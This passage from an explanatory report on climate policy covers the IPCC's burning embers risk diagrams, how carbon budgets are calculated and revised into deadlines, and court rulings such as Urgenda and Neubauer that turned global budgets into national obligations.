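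Victor and Kennel's panel would need several numbers, and so would the kind of broader list of aims that Hulme's argument supports. The Millennium Development Goals also had numerical targets and deadlines, such as halving extreme poverty by 2015.

Most of these measures are easier to connect to a government's own decisions than a global temperature is, but choosing their level is harder. Sweden can show that it will reach zero emissions in 2045, but whether 2045 is early enough depends on how much warming people are willing to accept.

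## Whether risk jumps at 1.5°C or 2°C: the IPCC's "burning embers" diagrams

Critics could hardly call the 1.5°C and 2°C limits arbitrary if the risks of climate change jumped at those temperatures. The IPCC's "burning embers" diagrams, named for their yellows and reds, show risk rising gradually with warming through both limits. But the experts who designed the diagrams blurred the colours on purpose, and some parts of the climate may have thresholds of their own.

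### Reading the bars

A burning embers diagram is usually a row of vertical bars next to a scale of global warming. The first five bars stood for the "reasons for concern", categories of risk that the IPCC introduced in 2001 to help governments decide what counts as "dangerous" interference with the climate:

- unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs, tropical glaciers and indigenous communities
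- extreme weather events, such as floods and tropical storms
- the distribution of impacts, especially the greater vulnerability of developing countries
- global aggregate impacts, such as total economic damage
- large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet

To read the diagram, one finds a level of warming on the scale and looks across at the colour of each bar. The colours have had these meanings since the IPCC's 2014 report, according to Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*:

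| Colour | Risk level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | Scientists cannot detect any impacts and attribute them to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | They can do both with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Impacts are severe and widespread |
| Purple | Very high | Severe impacts are very likely, and are irreversible or persistent, with little scope to adapt |

The levels do not measure a single quantity. Better monitoring can make a bar turn yellow at a lower temperature even if the harm is no worse than scientists had thought. The scale also ends at purple, so the diagram cannot show a risk growing beyond "very high".

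Neighbouring colours blend over a range of temperatures, which represents both a gradual increase in risk and the experts' uncertainty about where the increase occurs. A reader cannot tell how much of the blending is due to each.

### How experts choose the temperatures

No formula converts research into colours, so IPCC authors have to use their judgement. Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues (2020), in *Burning Embers*, describe the procedure for a 2019 IPCC report on land, which was more formal than earlier ones:

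1. The team reviewed more than 300 journal articles and entered the findings in a shared database.
2. The experts agreed on criteria for each risk level. A risk was moderate, for example, if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares.
3. Eight of the report's authors each estimated the temperature of every transition between levels. They gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, with reasons.
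4. They saw one another's estimates without names and could revise their own.
5. A facilitator led a discussion of each transition until the group agreed.

The anonymous rounds made it harder for one forceful expert to sway the rest, but they did not always bring the estimates closer together. For the stability of food supplies, the second round narrowed the spread of estimates for the transitions to moderate and to very high risk and barely changed it for the transition from moderate to high.

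The experts also rate their confidence in each transition. A narrower range usually means lower confidence, so they look for a compromise. In the reports from 2018 to 2022, according to Marbaix and colleagues, about 40% of transitions had high or very high confidence and about 15% had low confidence. Most of the low ratings were for the transition to very high risk. Fewer studies cover large amounts of warming, perhaps partly because the Paris limits led researchers to focus on 1.5°C and 2°C.

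### The first diagram and the dispute of 2007

The scientists who drew the 2001 diagram had no such procedure. They agreed on the transitions in meetings and did not document their reasoning systematically. The geographer Martin Mahony interviewed 13 scientists who had worked on versions of the diagram. *Epistemic geographies of climate change* (Mahony, 2013) reproduces an early draft in which every category reached the same threshold of harm at the same temperature. The team later set a separate temperature for each category.

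The team also considered a scale from green to red, modelled on Vellinga and Swart's traffic lights, but dropped the green because many people took it to mean "no risk". One author told Mahony that they had "skilfully blurred" the chart because they could not say that 1.9°C was good and 2.1°C was bad. Another said the team had no data for parts of the diagram.

An economist on the team recalled that the final colours were redder than the authors had agreed. He said everyone was too exhausted to keep arguing and expected nobody to take the diagram seriously. This is one person's memory of events a decade earlier, and other interviewees thought the transitions were extremely conservative. But both accounts suggest that another group could have drawn the bars differently.

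Governments disagreed about the diagram too. A German reviewer of the 2001 draft worried that the diagram made serious harm appear to begin only at 2 to 3°C, even though corals were already bleaching and glaciers retreating. A US reviewer complained that the next report's chapter on dangerous climate change "strays too far from the science into normative policy judgements".

Zommers and colleagues note that early drafts of the 2007 report had a placeholder for a new diagram, but the chapter at first updated the reasons for concern only in words. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) explains that, late in the process, a few of the chapter's authors decided over dinner to propose a new version for the summary, which government delegates must approve line by line. At the approval meeting in Brussels in April 2007, Italy and Spain supported the diagram, Switzerland called it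 too vague, and the United States asked for time and suggested moving it to a later report. The next day the delegates agreed to leave it out.

Stephen Schneider, who had led work on the chapter, blamed the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. *The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) quotes his account that the four accepted the text but rejected the figure as "too much of a judgment". That objection is hard to defend, because the text described the same judgements in words. The opponents' procedural argument was stronger, because the summary was supposed to reflect the chapter, which did not contain the new diagram.

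Mahony thinks economic interests do not fully explain the dispute. He argues that Americans tend to trust quantified evidence and to keep value judgements separate from it, whereas German environmental law has long favoured acting on early warnings. This difference may explain the reviewers' comments, but not why Russia and Saudi Arabia joined the opposition in Brussels.

The same chapter included a graph of the chances of exceeding 2°C, labelled as the EU's threshold for danger. Australia objected that the EU's endorsement was irrelevant, so the authors changed the label to "representative threshold of 1.4°C". This was the same temperature, measured from 1990 instead of pre-industrial times. Readers of the published chapter could easily have missed that the number came from politicians.

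Joel Smith, Schneider and their colleagues first submitted the updated diagram to *Nature* and *Science*, where reviewers also complained about its subjectivity, then published it in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2009. The IPCC restored the diagram in its 2014 report, adding a new colour, purple, and ratings of confidence. Delegates in Yokohama could not agree to draw a line at 1.5°C on this version.

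### How far the bars have moved

The bar for large-scale singular events has changed most. In the IPCC's 2001 report, the risk became high at about 5.5°C above pre-industrial levels. By 2017 researchers put that point at around 3°C, and in the IPCC's 2018 special report it was below 2°C. A government that had based its temperature limit on this bar in 2001 would have had to lower that limit by more than 3.5°C by 2018.

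Zommers and colleagues attribute most of the changes in the bars to new evidence. For large-scale events, scientists had learned more about how ice sheets shrank in past warm periods, and observations suggested that part of West Antarctica was already becoming unstable. But the experts had changed too, and only two of the nineteen people who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had worked on the 2001 version. Zommers and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of new evidence from those of new people and methods.

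The bars for threatened systems and for the distribution of impacts stayed fairly stable across several reports. The bar for extreme weather moved up slightly in 2014, probably in part because the IPCC had begun to require evidence that climate change caused the harm. If the experts had simply become more alarmed, all the bars would probably have moved down.

Between 2014 and 2022, several of the five bars again shifted by roughly 1°C. Scientists revised their estimate of past warming by less than 0.1°C over the same period, so changes in how temperature is measured explain very little of the shifts. The shifts were about twice as large as the gap between the two Paris limits, which is a good reason not to use the bars to choose between 1.5°C and, say, 1.7°C.

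People have nonetheless tried to derive a single danger threshold from the diagram. Mahony and Hulme describe how Schneider and Michael Mastrandrea marked where each of the 2001 bars began to turn red, and used these points to estimate that climate change becomes dangerous at about 3.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The average boundary between moderate and high risk was 1.35°C lower in the 2009 version, so a similar calculation would have given a little over 2°C.

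That is close to the limit governments were then negotiating, and a report from a scientific conference in Copenhagen that year drew a 2°C "guardrail" across the new bars. Mahony (2015) notes in *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* that people have used the diagram to argue both for and against a global threshold of danger.

### Is there a step between 1.5°C and 2°C?

The IPCC now draws bars for many specific risks, such as wildfire damage and deaths from heat. Marbaix and colleagues collected 147 of them, not counting the five reasons for concern. For each type of risk, they averaged the temperatures at which the bars are halfway between moderate and high:

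| Type of risk | Number of bars | Average midpoint (°C) | Range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities on low-lying coasts | 12 | 1.8 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Ocean ecosystems | 23 | 2.2 | 0.5–5.2 |
| Land ecosystems | 20 | 1.8 | 1.0–2.3 |
| Coastal ecosystems | 5 | 3.6 | 3.2–3.8 |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 1.7 | 1.1–2.5 |
| Living standards | 12 | 2.0 | 1.1–3.0 |
| Health | 25 | 1.8 | 0.8–3.1 |
| Food | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1–3.9 |
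| Water | 15 | 2.0 | 1.0–3.5 |

Most of the averages are near 2°C, but the individual risks are widely scattered. At 1.5°C, about a third of them are already at least halfway from moderate to high, and a little under 10% are at least halfway to very high.

Marbaix and colleagues also scored the risk levels from 0 for undetectable to 3 for very high. Around 1.5 to 2°C, the average score rises by roughly one level per degree. The half-degree between the Paris limits therefore adds about half a level, as experts had estimated in the UN dialogue, and a tenth of a degree adds about a tenth of a level.

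The median risk rises faster. It goes from moderate to high between 1.5 and 2°C in the regional assessments, and between 1.5 and 2.3°C in the global ones. This is the best support the diagrams offer for a 1.5°C limit, because a typical risk is still moderate at that level but soon becomes high. However, the 2018 report focused on present warming, 1.5°C and 2°C, which may have encouraged its experts to place transitions at those levels.

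Averages could also hide sudden changes. Suppose 100 risks each jumped from moderate to high at a different temperature, spread evenly between 1 and 3°C. Their average would rise smoothly, by half a level per degree. The bars are therefore good evidence that risks do not all jump at the same temperature, but individual risks could still jump suddenly.

The regional bars also leave out Asia and South America, and none is specifically for small islands, although some of the bars show the risk of coastal flooding. The governments that fought hardest for 1.5°C can therefore learn less from this comparison than European or North American governments can.

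### Can anyone check the judgements?

Critics say that the diagrams make personal judgements look like measurements. Mahony and Hulme accept that no assessment of climate risk can be perfectly objective, but object that readers cannot see how the experts moved from the research to the colours. The 2019 procedure partly addresses this by recording the experts' estimates and reasons. But Marbaix and colleagues report that a short explanation for each transition is still hard to find, and that some explanations exist only in the experts' own records, if at all.

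They also partly checked the general bars by combining 121 of the specific ones. The result closely matched the IPCC's separate bars for aggregate impacts and for the distribution of impacts, which suggests that the general bars are more than guesses. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, because IPCC authors produced both sets from overlapping research.

### Ice sheets and coral reefs

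Ice sheets are the clearest reason to think that a smooth bar could hide a threshold. The 2014 report lowered the temperature for large-scale events mainly because of evidence that ice sheets had shrunk during the last warm interval, when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. The German council had used the same interval to define a tolerable climate, but a temperature the earth has already experienced is not necessarily safe for today's coastlines.

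Crossing such a threshold would not necessarily cause a sudden jump in harm. According to the same report, people could probably adapt to the rising sea if the ice took a thousand years to melt. The danger depends on how fast the ice is lost as well as the temperature that starts the loss. The IPCC's experts had only medium confidence in their estimates for this bar because the timing is uncertain.

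Coral reefs respond much sooner. Warm-water corals are at very high risk by 3°C, while the risk to cold-water corals is only moderate at that level. The experts in the UN dialogue said the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C matters more for warm-water reefs than it does on average.

These systems give governments good reason to keep warming well below 2°C, but they don't provide an exact limit. The same kind of uncertainty about a threshold made cooperation so difficult in the laboratory games.

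## How carbon budgets turned a limit into a deadline, and how firm the deadline is

A government that accepts a limit of 1.5°C still does not know when its CO2 emissions have to stop. Researchers calculate a date by converting the limit into a remaining carbon budget and dividing that by current annual emissions. The Global Carbon Project expects the world to emit 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026. At that rate, the 150 billion tonnes it estimates remain for 1.5°C would last about three and a half years. The date is uncertain because the budget is a small remainder after several large and uncertain subtractions, and revisions to the science have moved the date by years.

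### Why warming depends on total emissions

Much of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air for centuries, whereas a city's smog clears within days once the smoke stops. Each year's CO2 emissions therefore add to those of every earlier year. Three 2009 papers in *Nature* turned this into numbers that policymakers could use.

Damon Matthews and colleagues found that warming is roughly proportional to all the CO2 ever emitted, at 1.0 to 2.1°C per trillion tonnes of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so this is about 0.27 to 0.57°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. Myles Allen and colleagues calculated that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon in total would most likely cause warming from CO2 to peak at 2°C. People had already emitted about half that amount. Malte Meinshausen and colleagues estimated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2050 would give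 the world a 25% chance of exceeding 2°C, and that emitting 1,440 billion tonnes would raise the chance to 50%.

Warming is proportional to total CO2 emissions because two effects happen to cancel. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and plants also absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne, so more of it stays in the air. Two effects also offset each other after emissions stop. The oceans go on absorbing CO2, which cools the surface, but they also absorb less heat, which warms it, so the temperature stays roughly level.

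CO2 stops adding to warming only when net emissions reach zero. If governments halved emissions and held them there, the world would still reach the limit, but in twice the time.

Scientists had proposed carbon budgets well before 2009. In *A history of the global carbon budget*, Lahn (2020) reviews the research since the 1980s and finds that researchers always had current policy debates in mind. He identifies three main shifts in how they thought a budget could help policymakers, and relates these partly to advances in climate science and partly to changes in the negotiations.

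In 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen conference, the German council proposed dividing a carbon budget among countries by population. This budget was much smaller than its 1995 one. Governments did not adopt the plan, and since the Paris Agreement many scientists and journalists have used the budget mainly to show how little time is left.

### The formula

The IPCC combines five quantities:

remaining budget = (limit − past warming − non-CO2 warming − delayed warming) ÷ warming per tonne − feedback correction

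Forster and colleagues update the inputs every year. Their values for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C are as follows:

- Past warming is the human-caused warming so far. They use the average for 2016–2025, which is 1.24°C.
- Non-CO2 warming is what they expect other gases and airborne particles to add in future, 0.10°C.
- Delayed warming is any further warming from past CO2 after emissions reach zero. The central estimate treats it as zero.
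- Warming per tonne is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2.
- The feedback correction allows for processes that the other terms miss, such as thawing permafrost, which releases carbon of its own. It is 7 billion tonnes.

The calculation has three steps:

1. 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 − 0 leaves 0.16°C.
2. 0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 gives 356 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the 2016–2025 period.
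3. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting those and the 7 billion for feedbacks leaves 136 billion.

Forster and colleagues' published figure is 130 billion tonnes, and the small difference probably comes from rounding in the inputs. At the 2025 emissions rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last until early 2029.

That is slightly earlier than their projection that human-caused warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030. They do not expect the dates to match exactly, because other gases and delayed effects also influence when the world reaches a given temperature.

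### What a tenth of a degree does to the date

At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, an error of 0.1°C in past warming changes the budget by about 220 billion tonnes, which is more than the entire remaining budget. The likely range for past warming is much wider, from 1.0 to 1.5°C. With the other terms unchanged, the low end gives a budget of about 670 billion tonnes and the high end minus 440 billion. A negative budget means people have already emitted too much to stay below the limit.

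The carbon budget also depends on emissions of other gases. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths. Depending on how well such cuts succeed, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller. If farmers and gas companies fail to cut methane, the world can burn less coal within the same limit. Cutting sulphur dioxide, by contrast, shrinks the budget, because the gas forms particles that reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming.

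The budget also depends on how much risk governments accept. These are some of the budgets that Forster and colleagues calculate from the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes of CO2:

| Limit | 17% chance of staying below | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 340 | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.6°C | 630 | 320 | 240 | 170 |
| 1.7°C | 930 | 500 | 390 | 300 |
| 1.8°C | 1,220 | 680 | 550 | 430 |
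| 2.0°C | 1,800 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

At current emissions, the budget for a 17% chance of staying within 1.5°C runs out in 2034, but the budget for an 83% chance runs out in 2026, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026). A shift of 220 billion tonnes has a much smaller relative effect on the 2°C limit, changing the budget for a 50% chance by about a fifth.

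Even these odds are too precise, since they reflect only the uncertainty in warming per tonne. When Forster and colleagues include uncertainty about delayed warming, other gases and feedbacks, some budgets for a high chance of staying within the lowest limits become negative.

Newspaper readers rarely see the odds behind these deadlines. *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years*, a 2025 report on the science news site Phys.org, used the central estimate. *World will surpass 1.5C warming limit in two years*, the Daily Climate's summary of a Guardian article, apparently drew on the same research. The headlines probably differ because the first used a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C and the second a chance of about two in three. In the table above, the budget for a 67% chance lasts just under two years.

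### How the published budgets rose and fell

The table below gives estimates for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. To make the dates comparable, the last column assumes emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year throughout.

| Estimate | Budget (billion tonnes of CO2) | Counted from the start of | Year it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2014 | 550 | 2011 | 2024 |
| IPCC, 2018 | 580 | 2018 | 2031 |
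| IPCC, 2021 | 500 | 2020 | 2031 |
| Forster and colleagues, 2025 | 130 | 2025 | 2028 |
| Forster and colleagues, 2026 | 130 | 2026 | 2029 |

By 2018, seven more years of emissions should have reduced the 2014 budget to about 260 billion tonnes, but the IPCC published a figure more than twice as large, mainly because it had changed its method. In 2014 it had relied on complex climate models, which simulated somewhat more warming than had actually occurred for the CO2 emitted up to then. In 2018 it started from observed warming and used models only for the warming still to come. The difference of about 0.15°C made the deadline seven years later.

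The change was defensible but hard to explain to the public. In Carbon Brief's *Carbon budgets Archives*, for example, an October 2018 article explains why the IPCC had "expanded the carbon budget", and another from eight months later reports that new ocean data could shrink it.

Between the 2021 and 2026 estimates the budget fell by about 370 billion tonnes, and roughly two-thirds of this was CO2 that people emitted in the meantime. New models of airborne particles lowered the estimate by about another 100 billion tonnes, because they implied that cleaner air would uncover more of the warming that the particles hide. A new set of scenarios and a higher estimate of past warming explain most of the rest.

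The estimate did not change from 2025 to 2026, although the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes over that year. Climate Change Tracker explains that human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, a revision of only 0.02°C is enough to offset a year of emissions. So in June 2026, RenewEconomy reported that the budget would run out in three years, just as Phys.org had a year earlier.

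The Global Carbon Project's estimate of 150 billion tonnes is larger than Forster and colleagues' 130 billion, even though it appeared five months later. The two are consistent if the Project counts from the start of 2027 and averages two estimates. Subtracting about 250 billion tonnes for 2020–2025 and 43 billion for 2026 from the IPCC's 500 billion leaves about 207 billion. Subtracting 43 billion from Forster and colleagues' 130 billion leaves 87 billion. The average is about 147 billion.

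The same calculation for the previous year, using the 2025 edition of Forster and colleagues' estimate, gives 169 billion tonnes. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2026) reported 170 billion. If this is how the Project arrives at its figure, the three and a half years partly reflect older science. The more recent estimate alone would leave about two years.

Total emissions are also easy to misread, because the carbon budget counts CO2 from deforestation and other changes in land use as well as fossil CO2. News reports in November 2026 said that fossil CO2 would fall by 0.4% that year, partly because the Iran conflict reduced oil use. But the Global Carbon Project expects total emissions to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

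### From a scenario to "12 years left"

The best-known climate deadline came from the IPCC's special report of October 2018. In scenarios that kept warming below 1.5°C or exceeded it only slightly, CO2 emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

The two dates fit the budget the IPCC published at the time. Suppose emissions stay at 42 billion tonnes a year until 2020, then fall linearly to 21 billion in 2030 (about 45% below the 2010 level) and linearly again to zero in 2050. Total emissions from the start of 2018 would be about 600 billion tonnes, close to the IPCC's 580 billion. Other dates would also have fit, with faster early cuts and a later zero, or slower early cuts and an earlier zero. But 2030 was a convenient year to report because most countries' first pledges under the Paris Agreement ended then.

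People came to treat 2030, a middle point on a path of emissions cuts, as the date of the disaster itself. On the day of the report's release, 12 years before that date, the Guardian told readers in a headline that they had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected member of the US Congress, said that young people feared the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change, though she later said she had not meant this literally.

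The IPCC expected warming to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate, and it described the risks as increasing gradually. In 2019, Myles Allen, who had helped write the special report and one of the 2009 papers, publicly asked campaigners to stop claiming that something globally terrible would happen in 2030, which the IPCC had not predicted.

### The case for deadlines

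A date far beyond the next election is easy for a minister to accept, and a budget shows why that minister's own decisions matter. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, the total is half of what it would be if they stayed constant over the same period. The date for reaching zero is therefore:

zero date = today + 2 × budget ÷ annual emissions − years of delay

A budget of 500 billion tonnes gives an even chance of staying below 1.7°C. To stay within it, emissions have to reach zero in about 24 years if they start falling at once from 42 billion tonnes a year. If governments wait five years, they use up 210 billion tonnes, and the remaining 290 billion allow only 14 years once cuts begin. The delay therefore leaves ten fewer years for replacing power stations, vehicles and boilers.

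An error of 220 billion tonnes in the budget would move the zero date by about ten years, but each year of delay would still bring that date forward by a year. The effect of delay is a better argument for acting soon than any particular date, because it holds whichever estimate is right.

Dates also give people something to demand. Young people in the 2019 school strikes often cited the 2030 figure. The United Kingdom adopted its 2050 net-zero target in June 2019, eight months after the IPCC report. The government's climate advisers relied on that report, but its 2050 date probably influenced them more than the slogan about 12 years.

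### The case against them

The harm from delaying emissions cuts builds up steadily and does not begin or end in 2030. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports a UN Environment Programme estimate that five more years of CO2 emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. Cuts are therefore still useful after the deadline, although the word "deadline" suggests they would be pointless.

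In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama, Oliver Geden, Mike Hulme and two colleagues objected mainly to a deadline's political effects. When the date passes and life goes on, some people will conclude that scientists raised a false alarm, and others may decide it is too late to do anything. Leaders who believe time has run out may also turn to drastic measures such as solar geoengineering, which cools the earth by reflecting sunlight away from it. The five wanted the IPCC to challenge the 12-year deadline openly instead of leaving that to journalists.

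*Now or Never* (2019), by Maxwell Boykoff and Olivia Pearman, discusses how media coverage of the special report shaped the deadline. An accurate headline would have needed a probability, a baseline year and a definition of net zero, so some simplification was inevitable. But "12 years to halve emissions" is only two words longer than "12 years left", and readers would have learned from it what had to happen in that time.

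Experiments give little support to either side. Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart (2021) gave American adults news stories that used the words "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The stronger terms did little to make readers more engaged, and "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. But they tested urgent language, and a deadline may work differently.

The laboratory games with an intermediate threshold, which modestly helped groups reach the final one, come closer to testing a real deadline. But the players knew exactly how much they had to pay and by when, unlike a newspaper reader who sees two different dates for the same limit.

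### Can the deadline ever expire?

Glen Peters, a climate researcher at the CICERO institute in Oslo, pointed out in *Beyond carbon budgets* (2018) that one study found emissions could continue at their current rate for 20 more years without warming exceeding 1.5°C, while another found the budget was already used up. He considered both results defensible because the studies differed in how they measured warming and treated other gases. He wanted researchers to stop presenting a single budget as the correct one.

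Geden was more worried about what politicians do with this flexibility. He complained that for years advisers had told governments that time was running out but the goal was still achievable if they acted now. When emissions kept rising, modellers could still show the goal as achievable by assuming a later peak, faster cuts or more removal of CO2 from the air. Politicians who had missed one deadline would get another, so nobody had to admit failure.

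The published estimates partly support him. The IPCC's 2014 figure implied that the 1.5°C budget would run out in 2024, while the latest estimates give dates between 2028 and 2030. But most of these revisions had scientific reasons, and some made the budget smaller. Researchers who were adjusting their results to spare politicians would be unlikely to have removed 100 billion tonnes from the budget because of airborne particles.

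Target dates for emissions cuts are a clearer example of what Geden describes. If emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes in 2026 to zero in 2050, they would total about 500 billion tonnes. That is nearly four times the budget Forster and colleagues estimate for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, and matches their budget for 1.7°C. Governments still promise net zero by 2050, often citing the 1.5°C limit, although eight years of high emissions have made reaching net zero by that date less likely to keep warming within it.

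The same has happened to the target for 2030. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) still said in November that greenhouse gas emissions had to fall by nearly half from 2019 levels by 2030 to keep a minimal chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. With four years to go, that would mean cutting them by about 15% every year. The UN Environment Programme had already set out slower cuts in its October report. Its pathway with the least overshoot requires emissions to fall 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 from 2025 levels, and even then warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C.

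The programme did say plainly that governments had lost the chance to meet the 1.5°C limit with little or no overshoot, so one deadline has now passed. It then set a new goal of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, more than twice the remaining budget estimated by the Global Carbon Project, and the programme is unsure whether anyone can remove that much.

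## Whether a global limit can bind a state: courts, fair shares and national carbon budgets

A global carbon budget covers the whole world, but a court can only give orders to the parties in front of it. Before judges can rule that a government allows too many emissions, someone has to decide how much of the global budget that country may use. The Paris Agreement doesn't set each country's share, and scientists cannot determine it because it depends on what countries owe one another. Judges in several countries have still had to address the question.

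### One country, three rules

A country's fair share is the part of the global budget it gets under a stated principle of equity. Germany shows how much the principle matters. In round figures, it has 1% of the world's people and emits 0.6 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or 1.4% of the world total. Since 1850 it has emitted about 95 billion tonnes from fossil fuels, or 5% of the world's.

The table uses three common rules to divide the remaining carbon budget among countries. Forster and colleagues estimate that this budget was 130 billion tonnes at the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. The historical responsibility rule adds past emissions to the remaining budget, divides the total among countries by population, and subtracts what each country has already emitted.

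| Rule | Calculation (billion tonnes of CO2) | Germany's share from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 1.4% of 130 | 1.8 |
| Equal per person | 1% of 130 | 1.3 |
| Historical responsibility, from 1990 | 1% of (1,100 + 130), minus 30 | −18 |
| Historical responsibility, from 1850 | 1% of (1,900 + 130), minus 95 | −75 |

Sharing by current emissions gives every country the same time to adjust, about three years in this case, but it rewards countries that have polluted heavily. Equal shares per person avoid that, but they ignore past emissions and the greater difficulty a poor country may have in replacing its coal plants. Counting past emissions follows the "polluter pays" principle, which the small island states invoked when they asked for a compensation fund. Critics reply that nobody in 1900 knew CO2 was dangerous, so some proposals start the count in 1990, the year of the first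 IPCC report. The later start reduces Germany's debt by three-quarters.

A country with a negative share would have to make up the difference by removing CO2 from the air or paying for cuts elsewhere, but it would not have to shut down its economy overnight.

The UNFCCC refers to equity and to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities" but gives no formula for dividing a carbon budget. If each government chooses the rule that gives it the largest share, the shares add up to more than the budget. China has about 17% of the world's people and causes nearly 30% of its CO2 emissions, so it gets more if the budget is divided according to current emissions. India, with about 18% of the people and 8% of the emissions, gets more if every person has an equal share. Using different rules, the two countries could together claim almost half the budget, although either rule applied to both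 would give them less than 40%.

### Urgenda and the 25% order

In 2015 The Hague District Court became the first court to order a government to cut emissions by a set amount. It ordered the Netherlands to cut them to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had sued because the state's target for 2020, taken from the EU, was only 20%. The appeal court confirmed the order in 2018, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the state's final appeal in December 2019. The judges relied on the UNFCCC and on the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges governments to protect people's lives and their private and family life. The Supreme Court summarises the case in *Dutch State to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 25%*.

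The 25% figure was the bottom of the 25 to 40% range that the IPCC gave in 2007 for industrialised countries as a group. The range corresponded to a greenhouse gas concentration of 450 ppm of CO2 equivalent, and so to a warming limit of about 2°C. Governments had repeated the range at UN conferences, and the Netherlands had planned a 30% cut until 2011. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) treated this international support as a reason to hold the state to the range.

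The range rested partly on judgements about fairness, because it summarised studies that had divided emissions between rich and poor countries by several different rules. The state pointed out that an average for a group doesn't settle what each member must do. The judges answered that the state had failed to explain why the Netherlands, with its high emissions per person, should do less than the group.

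The government more or less complied. The human rights network ESCR-Net's summary, *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda*, reports that the government consulted Urgenda about how to close the remaining gap and announced a package of measures in April 2020. It had also agreed to close all coal-fired power stations by 2030, including three that had opened only in 2015. Parliament passed a Climate Act in 2019, but International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* notes that work on the act had begun before the final ruling, which mainly added pressure to go faster.

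Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, so the state just met the order. The pandemic and a mild winter helped, and emissions rose again the following year. It is hard to tell how much of the cut the court caused.

### Neubauer and what would be left after 2030

German judges used a carbon budget more directly. The Climate Change Act of 2019 required Germany to cut emissions to 55% below 1990 levels by 2030. A group of mostly young people, including the activist Luisa Neubauer, challenged it as too weak. The Federal Constitutional Court had an estimate of Germany's remaining budget from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, a panel of professors. The panel put it at 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020, according to the news service Clean Energy Wire.

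The panel had divided the global budget by population and aimed for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.75°C. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) records that one group of complainants also divided by population but arrived at only 3.465 billion tonnes. That is about half the panel's figure, probably mainly because the complainants used a limit of 1.5°C. Clean Energy Wire gives the IPCC's global budget for 1.5°C as 420 billion tonnes from the end of 2017. Two years of emissions reduce that to about 336 billion, and Germany's share, at 1%, would be 3.4 billion.

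The court used the larger figure. If German CO2 emissions fell in a straight line from 2019 to 55% below the 1990 level in 2030, they would total about 6.4 billion tonnes from 2020 through 2030. That would leave only 0.3 billion tonnes for all later years, less than one year's emissions. The judges accepted that the panel's estimate was too uncertain to serve as an exact limit but did not think the legislature could ignore it.

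The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that the act violated fundamental rights because it did not sufficiently regulate emissions cuts from 2031 onwards. Almost every activity still causes some CO2 emissions, so a country that has used up its budget must restrict people's freedom drastically. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to correct this. It did not order a faster cut before 2030, and the Ecologic Institute, a German research institute, stresses that the court found no breach of the state's duty to protect people up to that year.

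Politicians responded within months by raising the 2030 target to 65% and moving the net-zero date from 2050 to 2045. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* notes that critics still considered the law too weak and saw no workable plan for enforcing its targets. After an amendment in 2024, Greenpeace, the environmental group Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens sued again, arguing that German policy no longer complied with the ruling.

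### Belgium, Switzerland and South Korea

In November 2023, a court again ordered a specific cut in emissions. In a case brought by the campaign group Klimaatzaak ("climate case"), the Brussels Court of Appeal ruled that Belgium's federal government, Flanders and the Brussels region must together cut emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. The judges considered this figure, which matched the EU's collective target, the minimum consistent with the science. The claimants had wanted deeper cuts. The court found no breach by Wallonia, the third region. Flanders appealed to Belgium's highest court.

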